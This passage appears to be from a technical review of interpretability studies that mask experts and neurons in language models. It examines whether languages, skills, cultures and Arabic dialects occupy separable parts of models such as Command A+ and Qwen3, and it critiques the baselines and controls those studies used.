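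Under the same assumption, the Arabic family's effect on Arabic would be 1.40 nats. Even if random masking did no harm to English, the ratio would be 0.43 ÷ 1.40, or 0.31, which still passes. The correction therefore seems more likely to add modules to the list than to remove Arabic from it.

A better baseline would also match how the researchers chose the experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* includes one. Its researchers shuffled the questions, used their method to select experts, and switched those experts off. The success rate with shuffled questions was only 2–3% above that of random selection, so the method was rarely just picking experts that matter for everything. For Command A+, one could shuffle the language labels before choosing the 16 experts.

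### What the main table leaves out

The table counts off-target effects only within the same domain, comparing languages with other languages, and maths with code and general questions. Salomone and colleagues say they scored every family on every category, but the table doesn't show how masking the Arabic experts affected maths or code. A family would pass as an Arabic module even if masking it raised the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and 0.90 on maths. The comparison languages are also few for a model trained on 48, and the effect on a fifth language could easily be larger than the largest effect on four.

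The study also does not show that the Arabic result holds under more than one metric, although it concludes that a claim of modularity should survive an independent corpus, more than one metric and a conservative statistical rule. For languages, the second metric was accuracy on Belebele, where scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. The Arabic experts therefore passed on two corpora, but only for text prediction. As with neurons, masking them may harm the model's understanding of Arabic much less than a sixfold rise in perplexity suggests.

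All the results come from a single run. The bootstrap measures how much they depend on the test items, but not how much they depend on the ten random sets or on the texts used to choose the families.

### Full precision and a second model

The main experiments used a compressed version of Command A+ that stores each expert weight in 4 bits. Compression could in principle blur differences between experts and hide modules that exist in the original. Cohere Labs reports negligible differences between the versions on benchmarks, but an ablation could still affect them differently.

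Salomone and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations on the 16-bit model. Masking the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic by 1.81 nats, compared with 1.80 before and 0.69 for the random baseline. Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule. Most other effects changed by at most a few hundredths of a nat. Spanish went from passing the pre-registered rule by 0.002 to failing it by 0.015, so only Arabic and maths still pass. Compression doesn't explain the failures, and the second Spanish result confirms that Spanish is too close to the threshold to call.

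The researchers also applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which Bandarkar and colleagues had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. This was a positive control, a case where the method ought to find something. The table shows the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between lists of heavily used experts:

| Model | Two languages | A language and a task or skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
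| Command A+ | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The method recovered the separation in Qwen3 but found much less of it in Command A+. The comparison is rough because the two models have different numbers of layers and the researchers used different texts and categories for each.

The control also tests less than the paper suggests. The published figures for Qwen3 describe routing, not the damage done by masking, so they can't show that the ablation test detects modules. They also concern the separation of languages from tasks. The overlap between languages is 0.60, which means that languages mostly share their experts, so Qwen3 is not known to have a separate module for each language.

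The test had no negative control, meaning a case known to have no module, so it is unclear how often the method would wrongly report a module. Families chosen with shuffled labels could also serve as this control.

### How well did routing predict the damage?

Heavy use was a poor guide to importance. When Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts most shared across all the categories, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by about 11 points at most. Masking just the 16 maths experts had lowered it by the same amount. The model evidently has good substitutes for its most widely shared experts.

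Lift did not predict selectivity, but the researchers also report that it correlates loosely with importance, because the two families with the highest lift, Arabic and maths, had the strongest effects on their own categories. The accuracy results for maths fit that claim, but in the main table, masking the code family damaged code more than masking the maths family damaged maths.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, found an even sharper mismatch in models that process both images and text. In Qwen3-VL, they identified 727 experts that together receive a quarter of all routing from image tokens and almost none from text tokens. Masking all of them lowered average accuracy on image-understanding tests by less than one percentage point, no more than masking random experts did.

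They then looked at the 16 experts per layer that image tokens use most, and split them into those used only for images and those also used for text. Both groups handle about the same share of image tokens (16.5% and 17.7%). Masking the image-only group lowered the score by 0.7 points, and masking the other group lowered it by 31.5. Almost all of the larger loss came from masking those experts on the text tokens in the question and answer. An expert's share of the routing for images was therefore a very weak indicator of whether the model needed it to understand images.

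Load balancing may give experts some preferences that serve no purpose. Another model, Kimi-VL, balances load by adding a learned bias to each expert's score. When Ge and colleagues removed this bias, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53, and the model's behaviour did not change. Command A+ also balances its experts with an added bias, so some of the preferences used to select its families may also come from load balancing.

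### One list of experts for every layer

The paper strongly implies that each family is a single list of 16 expert numbers, masked at all layers. Salomone and colleagues recorded routing separately for each layer, but they describe a family as its "top-16 experts" and the test as masking 16 of 128. They also say that the Spanish and Arabic families share experts 30 and 86, without naming a layer. If they had chosen 16 experts separately in each layer, a family would contain 512 entries, and identifying a shared expert would require a layer as well as a number. They don't state the design outright, but readers can check it against the frozen lists they released.

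This design is a problem because expert numbers are arbitrary. Expert 30 in one layer has different weights from expert 30 in the next, and nothing in the architecture links them. Swapping experts 30 and 31 in a single layer, together with their rows in the router's matrix, would leave the model's output unchanged. But masking "expert 30" would then remove a different expert in that layer, and the measured effect of the family could change.

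In other models too, an expert's number doesn't identify the same role in every layer. *Read-ME* (2024) examined the last two layers of Mixtral, an MoE model with eight experts per layer. Of the tokens that used experts 3 and 5 in layer 30, over 70% used experts 1 and 5 in layer 31. A token's path can therefore be quite predictable even when the expert numbers change between layers. *SAME* (2026) found that experts with the same number play different roles at different depths. For one task, expert 7 received the most weight in layer 10 and expert 3 in layer 20.

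A single list of expert numbers could miss most of a language's experts. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 32 layers has four strongly Arabic experts, with numbers scattered at random. That makes 128 Arabic experts, or one per number on average. By chance, about ten numbers would belong to an Arabic expert in three or more layers, and some others would in two. Masking the best 16 numbers in every layer would catch about 45 of the 128 Arabic experts, along with about 470 experts that have no special connection with Arabic.

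Compared with a complete list, a list like this does less damage to its own language and more to everything else, and both errors make it harder for a family to pass. The design therefore doesn't undermine the positive result for Arabic, although the experts responsible may be a small part of the family. But it weakens the negative results, since Chinese or Spanish could have modules whose expert numbers differ from layer to layer.

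It could even explain the Spanish family's effect on Arabic. Expert 30 in layer 20 might matter for Spanish, while a different expert, also numbered 30, might matter for Arabic in layer 3. Masking expert 30 in every layer would then harm both languages, even though no single expert matters for both.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* pools layers in a similar way. It averages each expert number's preference for Hebrew or English over all layers, although it notes that each layer routes tokens independently. By this measure, 28 of the 128 expert numbers in Qwen3-30B-A3B favour Hebrew, 44 favour English and 56 are shared. Averaging over unrelated experts tends to cancel out opposite preferences, so the model may have more language-specific experts than these figures suggest.

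Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing experts separately in each layer. They also masked only five layers at a time, so they could distinguish the roles of early and late experts. The study of Command A+ masked one list of experts at every depth, so it doesn't show in which layers the Arabic experts have their effect.

However, choosing experts layer by layer doesn't guarantee that the model needs them. The image-only experts in Qwen3-VL came from separate lists for each layer, and the random sets were matched in the same way, but the model hardly needed those experts. Repeating the Command A+ test with a list for each layer might reveal modules for Spanish and Chinese, or it might show that the model can do without the experts it uses more for those languages.

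## Why would languages separate when subjects and skills do not?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that neurons specialise by language because texts in different languages use different tokens, while texts on different subjects in one language use mostly the same ones. They applied the same selection method to four academic subjects and to English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and found strongly specialised neurons only for the languages and code. The contrast is real, but part of it comes from how they measured damage, and some skills do separate in larger models.

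### One method, two kinds of category

The study covers three instruction-tuned models without experts, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with 939,008 neurons in total. For subjects, it uses exam questions in quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For languages, it uses English Wikipedia articles, Spanish and Chinese text from a translation collection, and Python programming problems.

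They averaged the size of each neuron's activation, M, over the text in each category, and calculated the share that each category contributes:

share for Chinese = M(Chinese) ÷ [M(English) + M(Spanish) + M(Chinese) + M(code)]

A neuron that is equally active in all four categories has a 25% share for each. A neuron with a 60% share for Chinese is 4.5 times as active on Chinese as it is on average on the other three. The researchers excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons, because switching those off damages performance on everything. For each category, they then set the 2% of neurons with the highest shares to zero, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing a random set of the same size.

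| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65–1.14% |
| Average damage to the target | 0.121–0.181 in accuracy | 1.82–3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the others | 0.031–0.076 in accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

For subjects, 99% of neurons had no share above 39%. A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, even though no neuron responds mainly to one subject. For languages, masking one language's neurons hurt the others about as much as masking random neurons did, and slightly less in two models.

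The largest effect was a rise of 8.58 nats on Chinese text in Mistral. Without it, Mistral's average on-target damage falls from 3.37 to 1.63 nats. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on their language neurons, but their data can't establish this, because they compared only three models, each from a different family, and one language contributed so much to Mistral's average.

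### How much of the contrast comes from the measurements?

The figures in the top row of the table are directly comparable because they come from the same formula applied to activations in both cases. The damage figures are not, because they use accuracy for subjects and loss for languages. Accuracy can miss a lot of damage, as it did for the Vietnamese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

Masking also damages subjects more than the paper's word "flat" suggests. If the accuracy figures are fractions of 1, as seems likely, masking a subject's neurons lowered average accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in that subject and by 3 to 8 in the others. The paper gives 2.4 as the highest ratio between these two drops in any model, but a model with a drop of 0.031 in the other subjects and at least 0.121 in the target subject has a ratio of at least 3.9, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. Subjects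 may also differ in ways the averages don't show, since masking the elementary science neurons lowered accuracy in every subject.

Most of the neurons masked in the language experiments are not strongly specialised either. The four masked sets together contain about 8% of a model's neurons, while at most 1.14% have a share above 60%. At least six in seven of the masked neurons therefore have only a moderate preference. A moderate preference shared by thousands of neurons may be enough to produce the damage, or a small core of the masked neurons may produce most of it. In Mistral, masking only 0.5% of neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

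The researchers also point out that the sets for different languages have almost no neurons in common, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.003. This is weak evidence of separation, because the selection rule itself limits overlap. A neuron's four shares add up to 100%, so a high share for Spanish leaves little for Chinese. As a result, the language sets overlap less than two random sets of 2% of the neurons, which would have a similarity of about 0.010. Most of the subject sets are just as distinct, although they do not behave like modules.

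### Code neurons and mathematics

Code looks like a separate module when the alternatives are English, Spanish and Chinese. It looks less separate once mathematics joins the comparison. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which are in English, and measured accuracy in percent:

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
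| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Accuracy was 17, 24 and 16 points lower with the code neurons masked than with random neurons masked. Each score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so these differences are too large to be noise, although their exact size depends on a single random set. In Qwen, masking random neurons appeared to improve accuracy, so the drop from masking code neurons is only 12 points when measured against the intact model.

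Some of the code neurons may respond to features that code shares with mathematics. None of the four text collections is mathematical, so a neuron that responds to digits, equals signs or step-by-step calculation could be classed as a code neuron because programs contain more of these than Wikipedia does. Adding a collection of mathematical text would show how many neurons are still classed as code neurons.

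Code and mathematics are also hard to separate with other methods. In Command A+, masking the code experts also made the model worse at mathematics. Salomone and colleagues suggest that skills use some of the same parts of the model, so they separate less cleanly than languages, which look different on the page.

In Llama, masking the English and Chinese neurons also lowered mathematics scores, by 13 and 10 points relative to random masking. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the different Chinese results to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training, but they have no figures for this. The ranking is surprising because masking Qwen's Chinese neurons lowered its score by only 1.3 points, though one would expect a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to have seen the most Chinese mathematics.

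### Skills that do separate

Neurons can specialise in skills even when all the text is in one language. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks in four domains: language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

The researchers chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They gave a model two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron as follows:

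score = (activation on problem 1 − activation on problem 2) × gradient

The gradient here is that of the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero, however active it is. The researchers then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their values from the other version of each problem, and tested the model on every other task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

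| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and code, which share many neurons, so this study also groups code with mathematics.

These results don't directly contradict the null result for academic subjects. Answering a biology question and answering a history question may both mainly require recalling a fact, while judging someone's feelings and predicting where a ball will land require different kinds of inference. The selection methods also use different criteria. A neuron that is active on every exam question but helps determine the answer only in physics would have equal shares across subjects, so it would never enter a subject's set.

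Model size is another possible reason. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The models in which subjects failed to separate have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in which skills did separate.

At least some of the separation between skills comes from what a model has to compute, rather than from differences in vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people, but the researchers report that neuron overlap still depended on the kind of reasoning after they controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

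### Why different tokens might train different neurons

The proposed explanation for languages relies on how training changes weights. In the simplest form of training, each step changes a neuron's output vector w by

change in w = −η × n × g

where n is the neuron's activation, η is a small constant that sets the step size and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the block's output. If a neuron is inactive on Chinese text, n is zero and Chinese text doesn't change its output vector at all. Suppose a neuron starts out slightly more active on Chinese tokens than on English ones. Chinese text will then have more influence on what it contributes, and over billions of tokens it may become useful mainly for Chinese. Questions about cells and questions about equations share most of their words, so they activate and update much the same neurons.

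Armstrong and colleagues infer the role of token overlap from the contrast between subjects and languages. They did not train any models, measure how many tokens their languages share, or compare the updates each language produces. The languages also differ in grammar, and the study's texts differ in genre, so token overlap is not the only possible cause.

Their panel is also a weak test of whether token overlap matters, because it has no closely related languages. The nearest pair is English and Spanish. If token overlap matters, Spanish and Portuguese should separate less than Spanish and Chinese. The Chinese–Japanese group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fits that prediction, since the two languages share many characters. The overlap between the masked sets doesn't fit it, because in Llama and Mistral the Spanish set shares more neurons with the Chinese set than with the English one, though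 all these overlaps are tiny.

Chinese in Command A+ is a harder counterexample. Its experts clearly failed the test because of the damage to English, even though Chinese has its own script and vocabulary. Salomone and colleagues cite these same features when they describe Arabic as a surface property of the text that a router can easily pick out. Either something other than shared tokens matters, or the method missed the experts that Chinese depends on.

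### Training on two copies of English

Researchers can isolate the effect of tokens by training a model on two copies of the same language. They duplicate the vocabulary, so that "house" has one token in the first copy and an unrelated token in the second. The two copies have identical grammar, meaning and word frequency.

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, did this with small models and measured whether equivalent texts in the two copies change the weights in the same direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With equal amounts of text in each copy, the similarity was only 0.07, as the token explanation predicts. Sharing a model even made predictions slightly worse, with a perplexity of 26.1 in each copy, compared with 25.3 for a model trained on the same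 amount of text in one copy alone.

The balance of the data mattered too. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the similarity of the updates rose to 0.53, and perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that text alone. Different tokens therefore don't always lead to separate weights. With English and French, however, changing the balance hardly affected the similarity, so the finding may not apply to the many real models trained mostly on English.

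Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested whether a model can use a fact in one language after reading it in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as what a fictional company sells, and inserted texts about them into the training data up to 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted this equation to the model's accuracy on questions in language A:

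accuracy = α + β(A) × exposures in A + β(B) × exposures in B

The ratio β(B) ÷ β(A) is the value of reading a fact in language B relative to reading it in A. It is 100% if the language makes no difference and 0% if nothing carries over. The table gives the average of both directions for models with 360 million parameters:

| Training languages | Transfer of facts |
|---|---|
| Two copies of English, no shared tokens | −2.6% |
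| The same, sharing the 2% most frequent tokens | 59.9% |
| The same, sharing all tokens but with meanings shuffled | −2.6% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic with each word replaced by English tokens for its translation | 12.6% |
| The same, with the dictionary shuffled | 3.0% |

The slightly negative values are noise around zero. Giving two otherwise identical languages different tokens stopped facts from transferring between them, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. When matching tokens started with identical vectors, transfer still reached only 78.6%, because training moved the vectors apart.

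However, shared tokens did not help unless they also had the same meanings. An explanation based on shared meaning as well as shared tokens fits the results for subjects and code. Physics and history questions share their most frequent words, which mean the same in both. Python uses English words such as "for", "class" and "return" but gives them special functions, which may be why code separates from English despite the overlap.

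*False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) is more favourable to overlap. In models trained on six pairs of real languages, any token overlap was better for transfer than none, though tokens with shared meanings helped most. The models were tested on reading and inference rather than invented facts, and even the least similar tokens in two real languages may have more in common than randomly shuffled ones.

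For Arabic, tokens are evidently only part of the barrier to transfer. Replacing the Arabic words with English tokens increased transfer about fourteenfold, but reading a fact in the other language still helped only an eighth as much as reading it in the same one. The converted text keeps Arabic grammar and word order, and the word-by-word dictionary ignores context, so either could explain some of the remaining gap.

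None of this shows directly that different tokens create language-specific neurons. Gaber and colleagues measured knowledge and did not ablate anything. A model could store a fact separately for two languages and still process both with many of the same neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank found that BLOOM uses similar neurons for the same concepts in Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, although each language has its own script. These languages belong to one family, so their structural similarity may make up for a lack of shared tokens.

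### Routers, chance and imposed separation

An experiment with a small mixture-of-experts model gives some idea of how much specialisation a router has to learn. Gopinath and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter model on English and German, with eight experts in each of four layers. They measured how well the choice of experts predicts whether a word is an irregular form, follows a regular grammatical rule or helps to structure a sentence. The score was 0.115 with a trained router, 0.027 with a router frozen at its random starting values and 0.002 with random routing.

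About a quarter of the specialisation thus appeared with an untrained router. A frozen router still sends similar vectors to the same experts, so differences between tokens are enough for experts to begin specialising. The score measures specialisation by word type rather than by language, and the study did not vary token overlap or mask any experts, so it provides only indirect evidence about language modules.

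Chance mattered too, since the random seed determined which language the routing favoured when the two were mixed from the start. Both runs used the same languages and tokens, so token overlap can't explain which one the routing favoured.

Developers can also impose separation during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that lets chosen texts update only a reserved set of weights, and switches those weights off while the model trains on everything else. Setting the reserved weights to zero afterwards is meant to remove what the model learned only from the chosen texts. Because the method directly controls which weights each text can change, it could in principle be used on two subjects that share nearly all their vocabulary.

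### Does culture separate from language?

Culture would be a useful test of the token explanation, because people with different cultures can share a language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to six cultures, which they label English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They collected 85.2 million tokens of text, including proverbs, idioms, literature and survey answers about values.

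They selected language neurons by applying LAPE to Wikipedia, and culture neurons by applying the same entropy formula to cultural texts. They call a culture neuron "pure" if it is not also one of that culture's language neurons. Across four models, 56.7% of culture neurons were pure on average. Setting a culture's pure neurons to zero raised perplexity on its texts by about 76.3% as much as setting all its culture neurons to zero, with little effect on the other cultures.

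The researchers conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language. But the six cultures largely correspond to six languages, and the survey statements about German culture, for example, are written in German. A neuron that responds to German proverbs but falls just outside the top 1% on German Wikipedia would count as a pure culture neuron, even if it responds only to informal German. Two collections of German text on different topics might produce lists of neurons that differ just as much.

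They also found no culture neuron shared by all six cultures. The method practically guarantees this, because a neuron that fires often for all six has high entropy, so the method does not select it. Comparing Mexican and Spanish texts, both in Spanish, would separate culture from language much better and show whether neurons specialise when most of the tokens and their meanings stay the same.

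## Does Arabic separate because of its script, and do its dialects separate too?

Script is probably part of why Arabic has separable experts in Command A+, but the experiment can't show how much script matters, because none of the languages compared with Arabic uses the Arabic script. Dialects of Arabic share a script and much of their vocabulary. In the two models where researchers have looked for dialect neurons, those neurons account for only a small part of the difference between a dialect and standard Arabic.

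### Selective compared with what?

Whether a set of units counts as selective depends on which other languages are tested. Salomone and colleagues compared Arabic with English, Spanish and Chinese. Their rule uses the largest off-target effect, so adding another language could make a passing set fail, but never the reverse. Their result means that 16 experts matter much more for Arabic than for those three languages, not that they matter only for Arabic.

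How selective a language's neurons look can depend heavily on which other languages are included. Neurons associated with Chinese look selective when compared only with English, but when researchers included Japanese, they found that most of these neurons also serve other languages, mainly Japanese.

Arabic has possible partners too. Persian and Urdu use versions of the Arabic script but belong to the same language family as English and Spanish. Many people type Arabic in Latin letters. Maltese, one of the languages Command A+ covers, descends from a form of Arabic but uses the Latin alphabet. Masking the Arabic experts and measuring the loss on these languages would separate two explanations that the original comparison can't:

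| Test text | Script | Relation to Arabic | Damage if the experts serve the script | Damage if they serve the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian or Urdu | Arabic | Unrelated, with many borrowed words | Large | Small |
| Romanised Arabic | Latin | The same language | Small | Large |
| Maltese | Latin | Closely related | Small | Moderate |

Persian would be an imperfect test. It has borrowed many Arabic words and often spells them the same way, so any damage might come from shared vocabulary rather than shared script. Comparing the loss on borrowed words with the loss on native Persian words would help separate the two effects.

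Researchers would also have to subtract the effect of random masking before applying the one-third rule to Persian. The Arabic family would fail the rule if masking it raised the loss on Persian by more than 0.60 nats. If Persian is as easy to damage as Arabic, masking almost any 16 experts might raise the loss by nearly that much.

### Script, ancestry or training data?

Script and vocabulary can't fully explain why Arabic separates, given the result for Chinese. Salomone and colleagues favour that explanation but acknowledge that, with only one surviving module, they can't say "why Arabic is special".

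Ancestry doesn't explain the difference either. Arabic is unrelated to the other three languages, but so is Chinese, and the only related pair is English and Spanish. Masking the Spanish experts also hurt the model's Arabic more than its English, which neither ancestry nor script would predict, though this may only mean that the model's Arabic is easy to damage.

How much Arabic separates could depend on how much of it is in the training data. A model trained on plenty of Arabic text may come to use the same experts for Arabic as for English, while a model trained on little may concentrate Arabic in a few experts, which would make the language easier to remove.

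Cohere has published little that would settle this. In its launch announcement, Cohere (2026) promises "robust support" for Arabic, Japanese and Hindi, but doesn't give Arabic's share of the training text. Some developers of Arabic-centred models disclose more. *Jais 2* (2026) reports a final mix of 28% Arabic, 40% web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic data.

The Jais developers also trained models with 6.7 billion parameters on two candidate mixes, one with 20% Arabic and the other with 8%. Both had 40% web text, and the mix with less Arabic had more mathematics and code instead. Ablating the Arabic neurons in a pair of models like these would directly test the training-data explanation. No comparable pair exists for Command A+.

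The model's tokenizer affects how to read the Arabic result. VentureBeat reports that Cohere's new tokenizer needs 20% fewer tokens for responses in Arabic. Each token therefore covers about 1.25 times as much text, so the same damage to a passage produces a larger rise per token. With the old tokenizer, a rise of 1.80 nats would have been about 1.44. A third of that is 0.48, which is still above the 0.43 nats for English, so the Arabic family would still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

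Comparing the total loss on translations of the same passage would avoid the problem, because the content would be the same in each language even if the number of tokens differed.

### What routing adds

The closest thing to a test with romanised Arabic is a comparison of routing. Bandarkar and colleagues report that romanised and standard Arabic have "much lower routing divergence" than unrelated pairs such as Bengali and French, even in the middle layers. So by that depth the router seems to respond to more than the script. Their other example of a related pair, Bengali and Assamese, is less informative because the two languages also share a script.

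Two languages can be more alike than Bengali and French and still differ considerably, though, and most languages use similar experts in the middle layers anyway. Script may matter much more near the first and last layers. Verma and colleagues found that LAPE selects almost entirely different neurons for Hindi in its native script and Hindi in Latin letters, and in many models those neurons cluster near the first and last layers.

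Evidence from the last layer points towards script. Chen and colleagues compared routing for 13 languages in the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and included Persian beside Arabic to examine the effect of script and shared vocabulary. They conclude that routing is more similar for languages that share a family or have similar writing systems. Most of their examples can't separate the two causes. Russian and Ukrainian, for instance, are related and both use Cyrillic. Chinese and Japanese are better evidence for the effect of script, because they share characters but belong to different families.

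However, having its own script doesn't guarantee a language its own experts. In the same model, Chen and colleagues put Arabic in the group of well-resourced languages that have few exclusive experts. Arabic, Korean and Bengali each have a script that no other language in the ten-language comparison uses, but only Bengali is in a group with many exclusive experts. Bengali has much less training data than the other two, so in Qwen3 the amount of data seems to matter more than the script.

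This doesn't contradict the result for Command A+, because the two studies use different criteria. An exclusive expert in Qwen3 has to pass a fixed threshold, while the Arabic family in Command A+ is the 16 experts with the highest lift, however high that is. Chen and colleagues' main masking experiment used a mathematics test that doesn't include Arabic, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3 depends on its Arabic experts.

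### Giving each script its own expert

Some developers have separated scripts on purpose. Many Egyptians write their dialect in both Arabic and Latin letters. Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025), in *MixtureKit*, trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each script, then combined the feed-forward blocks of the two copies as experts in a single model. The first two columns below give average scores on tests in each script, and the third gives a score for converting text from one script to the other:

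| Model | Arabic script | Latin script | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic-script copy | 53.2 | 44.6 | 26.2 |
| Latin-script copy | 48.9 | 48.1 | 80.6 |
| Ordinary model of the same size | 53.0 | 49.1 | 80.4 |
| The two copies combined | 55.9 | 52.3 | 83.9 |

Each copy scored three to five points higher than the other on its own script. But the ordinary model roughly matched the better copy on both scripts, so a model can handle them just as well without separating them. The combined model scored highest, but it uses about 6 billion parameters per token instead of 4 billion. Because the developers assigned each script to an expert, the results don't show whether a model would separate them by itself.

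### Looking for dialect neurons

Comparing Arabic dialects varies the language while holding the script constant. Most formal writing is in Modern Standard Arabic, while people speak regional dialects that differ from it, and from each other, in vocabulary and grammar. Models are trained on far more standard Arabic than dialect, and often answer in standard Arabic even when the question is in a dialect.

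Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, searched for dialect neurons in two instruction-tuned Arabic models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. They say that the overlap between dialects makes their features hard to disentangle at the neuron level, citing an earlier study of Arabic transformers by Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues (2022).

They applied LAPE to translations of the same sentences into standard Arabic and the dialects of Cairo, Rabat, Beirut, Aleppo, Doha and Riyadh. They used much the same thresholds as Tang and colleagues. Because the sentences are translations, differences in subject matter can't explain which neurons LAPE selected.

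The study compares seven varieties of Arabic and no other languages, so LAPE can find only neurons that distinguish the varieties from each other. It rejects a neuron that fires equally often on all seven, even if that neuron never fires on any other language. The same neuron would look specific to Arabic if the comparison included English and Chinese.

The neurons that Elozeiri and colleagues found are mostly in the models' final layers. The last three of ALLaM's 32 layers contain 69.5% of them, and the last five of Fanar's 42 layers contain 50.6%. They infer that the models don't encode dialect mainly through early surface cues such as spelling. That is plausible, but neurons for whole languages are also concentrated in late layers in several instruction-tuned models, so the pattern may have little to do with dialects.

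To compare the varieties, the researchers used Jaccard similarity:

| Average overlap | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic and a dialect | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Two dialects | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If the sets of neurons are equal in size, two dialects share 57% of them in ALLaM and 71% in Fanar, while standard Arabic and a dialect share about 17% in ALLaM and 25% in Fanar. The overlap is especially high between neighbouring dialects, such as those of Aleppo and Beirut.

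Part of the gap may come from comparing one standard variety with six dialects. A neuron that fires only for standard Arabic has zero entropy and easily qualifies. Neurons that fire for only one dialect are probably rarer, because each dialect has five others to resemble, so more of the qualifying dialect neurons will be shared by several dialects. Still, standard Arabic is well separated from the dialects even though they share a script, so these neurons can't be responding to script alone.

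### Turning up neurons or adding a vector

Elozeiri and colleagues tried two ways to make the models write in a dialect. The first was to multiply the activations of the dialect's neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. Also suppressing the neurons of standard Arabic or other dialects did not consistently help.

The second method changes the whole residual stream. At one layer, the researchers averaged the stream vectors for a sentence in the dialect, subtracted the average for its standard Arabic translation, and averaged these differences over many sentences:

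v = average of [h(dialect sentence) − h(standard Arabic translation)]

While the model wrote its first 30 tokens, they added a multiple of v to the stream at that layer. Pairs of annotators who speak each dialect then graded how authentic the answers were, from 1 to 5. The first three columns of the table give their average grades for prompts in the dialect. The last column gives grades from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for prompts in standard Arabic:

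| Model and dialect | No steering | Neurons | Vector | Vector, standard Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
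| Fanar, Syrian | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With dialect prompts, turning up the neurons helped with Egyptian and Moroccan but made ALLaM's Saudi and Syrian answers slightly less authentic. Adding the vector worked better for every combination of model and dialect except Saudi in Fanar, where both methods had little effect. The paper says that annotators confirmed the gain in authenticity for all eight combinations, but its table shows the Saudi score in Fanar falling from 1.14 to 1.13.

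The more authentic answers were sometimes less fluent and coherent. Adding the vector lowered the fluency of Fanar's Moroccan answers from 3.9 to 2.2 and their coherence from 3.7 to 2.5.

The two methods differ most on standard Arabic prompts. Turning up the neurons failed completely, with authenticity scored at the minimum of 1, while the vector often produced dialect, at least in ALLaM. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that a few neurons can reinforce a dialect but not induce it.

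Some of this failure may come from doubling the neurons' activations, which has no effect on an activation of zero and very little on one close to zero. Many of the Egyptian neurons probably fire rarely after a standard Arabic prompt, since they were selected for firing more on some varieties than on others. *Language Arithmetics* avoided this problem by adding a language's average activation to its neurons, which can turn on a neuron that was off. The same method might also induce a dialect.

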